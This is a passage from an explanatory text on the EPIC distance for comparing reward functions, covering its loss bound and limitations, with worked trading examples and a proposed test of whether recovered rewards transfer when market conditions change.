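The distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are opposites. Using a correlation means that doubling a reward or adding a constant makes no difference. The second step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

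R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are states drawn at random and A is a random action. If shaping has raised the reward for entering s′, it has lowered the reward for leaving s′ to match, so the first term in the brackets cancels the increase. The second term does the same for s, and the third removes any constant. Paper gains and realised gains, which differed only by shaping in the earlier example, would therefore have a distance of zero.

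In the maze, EPIC predicted which rewards would work. Over transitions from random movement, the distance from the true reward was 0.04 for the reward learned from labels and 0.07 for the one learned from comparisons, but 0.57 and 0.78 for the two AIRL rewards. Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits the loss under any dynamics:

loss ≤ 16K · (size of the true reward) · distance / (1 − γ)

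The "size" is a root-mean-square average over the chosen transitions. K measures how well those transitions cover the ones that the best policies for the two rewards would make, and its best possible value is 1. Even when K is 1, the distance has to be below about 0.06 for the limit to be less than one typical reward per step. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that the loss disappears as the distance approaches zero.

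The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the researchers choose. The mirage reward was 0.02 from the true one over random movement, almost exactly zero over the expert's path, and 0.40 over a mixture of the two, which reached the far side of the wall more often. Similarly, a comparison based only on recorded trades could miss a serious error in how a reward treats crashes. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact calculation needs every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

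Noisy prices can also make the EPIC distance small between rewards that lead to opposite behavior. Suppose an agent can be either long or flat, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $10 at each step. One reward pays the agent its profit plus $1 for every step it is long, and another pays its profit minus $1 for every such step. The agent does best by always going long under the first reward and always staying flat under the second. But the $10 moves account for most of the variation in both rewards, so the EPIC distance between them is only about 0.10 if γ is close to 1 and the agent is long in half the transitions.

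*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC can guarantee that a small distance means a small loss relative to what is at stake. Gleave and colleagues' limit still holds, because the $10 moves also increase the size of the reward in their formula. Averaging each reward over the possible price moves before comparing them would solve the problem in this example and give a distance of 1, the maximum. The comparison would then apply only to the price behaviour used for the averaging, so a study of transfer would have to repeat it for each new market.

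A real trader's true reward isn't available for comparison, but a firm could still use EPIC to check consistency. It could recover a reward from the same trader's records in each of two years and measure the distance between the two rewards. A large distance would mean that the trader's preferences had changed or that at least one estimate was wrong. A small distance would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the firm could have misjudged the trader's forecasts in the same way both times.

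### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would use real records and a change that the traders had to respond to, such as a new fee schedule or a lower position limit. It could go as follows:

1. Collect order or holdings records from before and after the change, along with each trader's limits, and preferably forecasts that the traders logged at the time.
2. Using only the earlier records, recover a reward and train a behavioural clone. Ask a designer to write a third contender, a reward that uses the same features, with the same data and the same number of attempts to tune it.
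3. Freeze all three before looking at the later records.
4. Train new agents on both rewards under the old conditions, to check that each reward can train an agent at all.
5. Put the new fee or limit into the market model, including price impact, and train new agents on the frozen rewards with the same algorithm.
6. Compare the agents and the clone with what the traders did after the change.

The last step avoids much of the noise in returns. Suppose the recovered reward predicts 62% of the traders' later choices and the clone predicts 60%, with exactly one of them right on 10% of the choices. About 2,000 independent choices would usually be enough to detect the difference, while confirming BRaG's lead on the Dow from returns could take 171 years. One trader's choices are not independent, so the study would need many traders. If an exchange changed fees for only some shares, the others would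 provide a control group, which would help separate the effect of the fee from anything else that happened that month.

An agent can predict what traders do and still trade badly, so the study should also score each agent on an objective that the investor chose in advance, such as return after costs minus a variance penalty. This second score would be much noisier, and it would depend on forecasts as well as on the reward. A better reward can still produce worse realised results, as in Tavakoli and colleagues' test on US industries, so all the agents should receive the same forecasts.

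The study would need to test several changes, in calm, volatile and falling markets, because a reward that works after a fee increase in a calm year may still lead to bad trades in a crash. If the recovered reward beat the clone only after the changes, that would be good evidence of transfer. If the hand-written reward did just as well, the firm would not need to recover one. If the recovered reward failed in step 4, before anything had changed, the researchers would need to fix the reward or the training algorithm before testing transfer.
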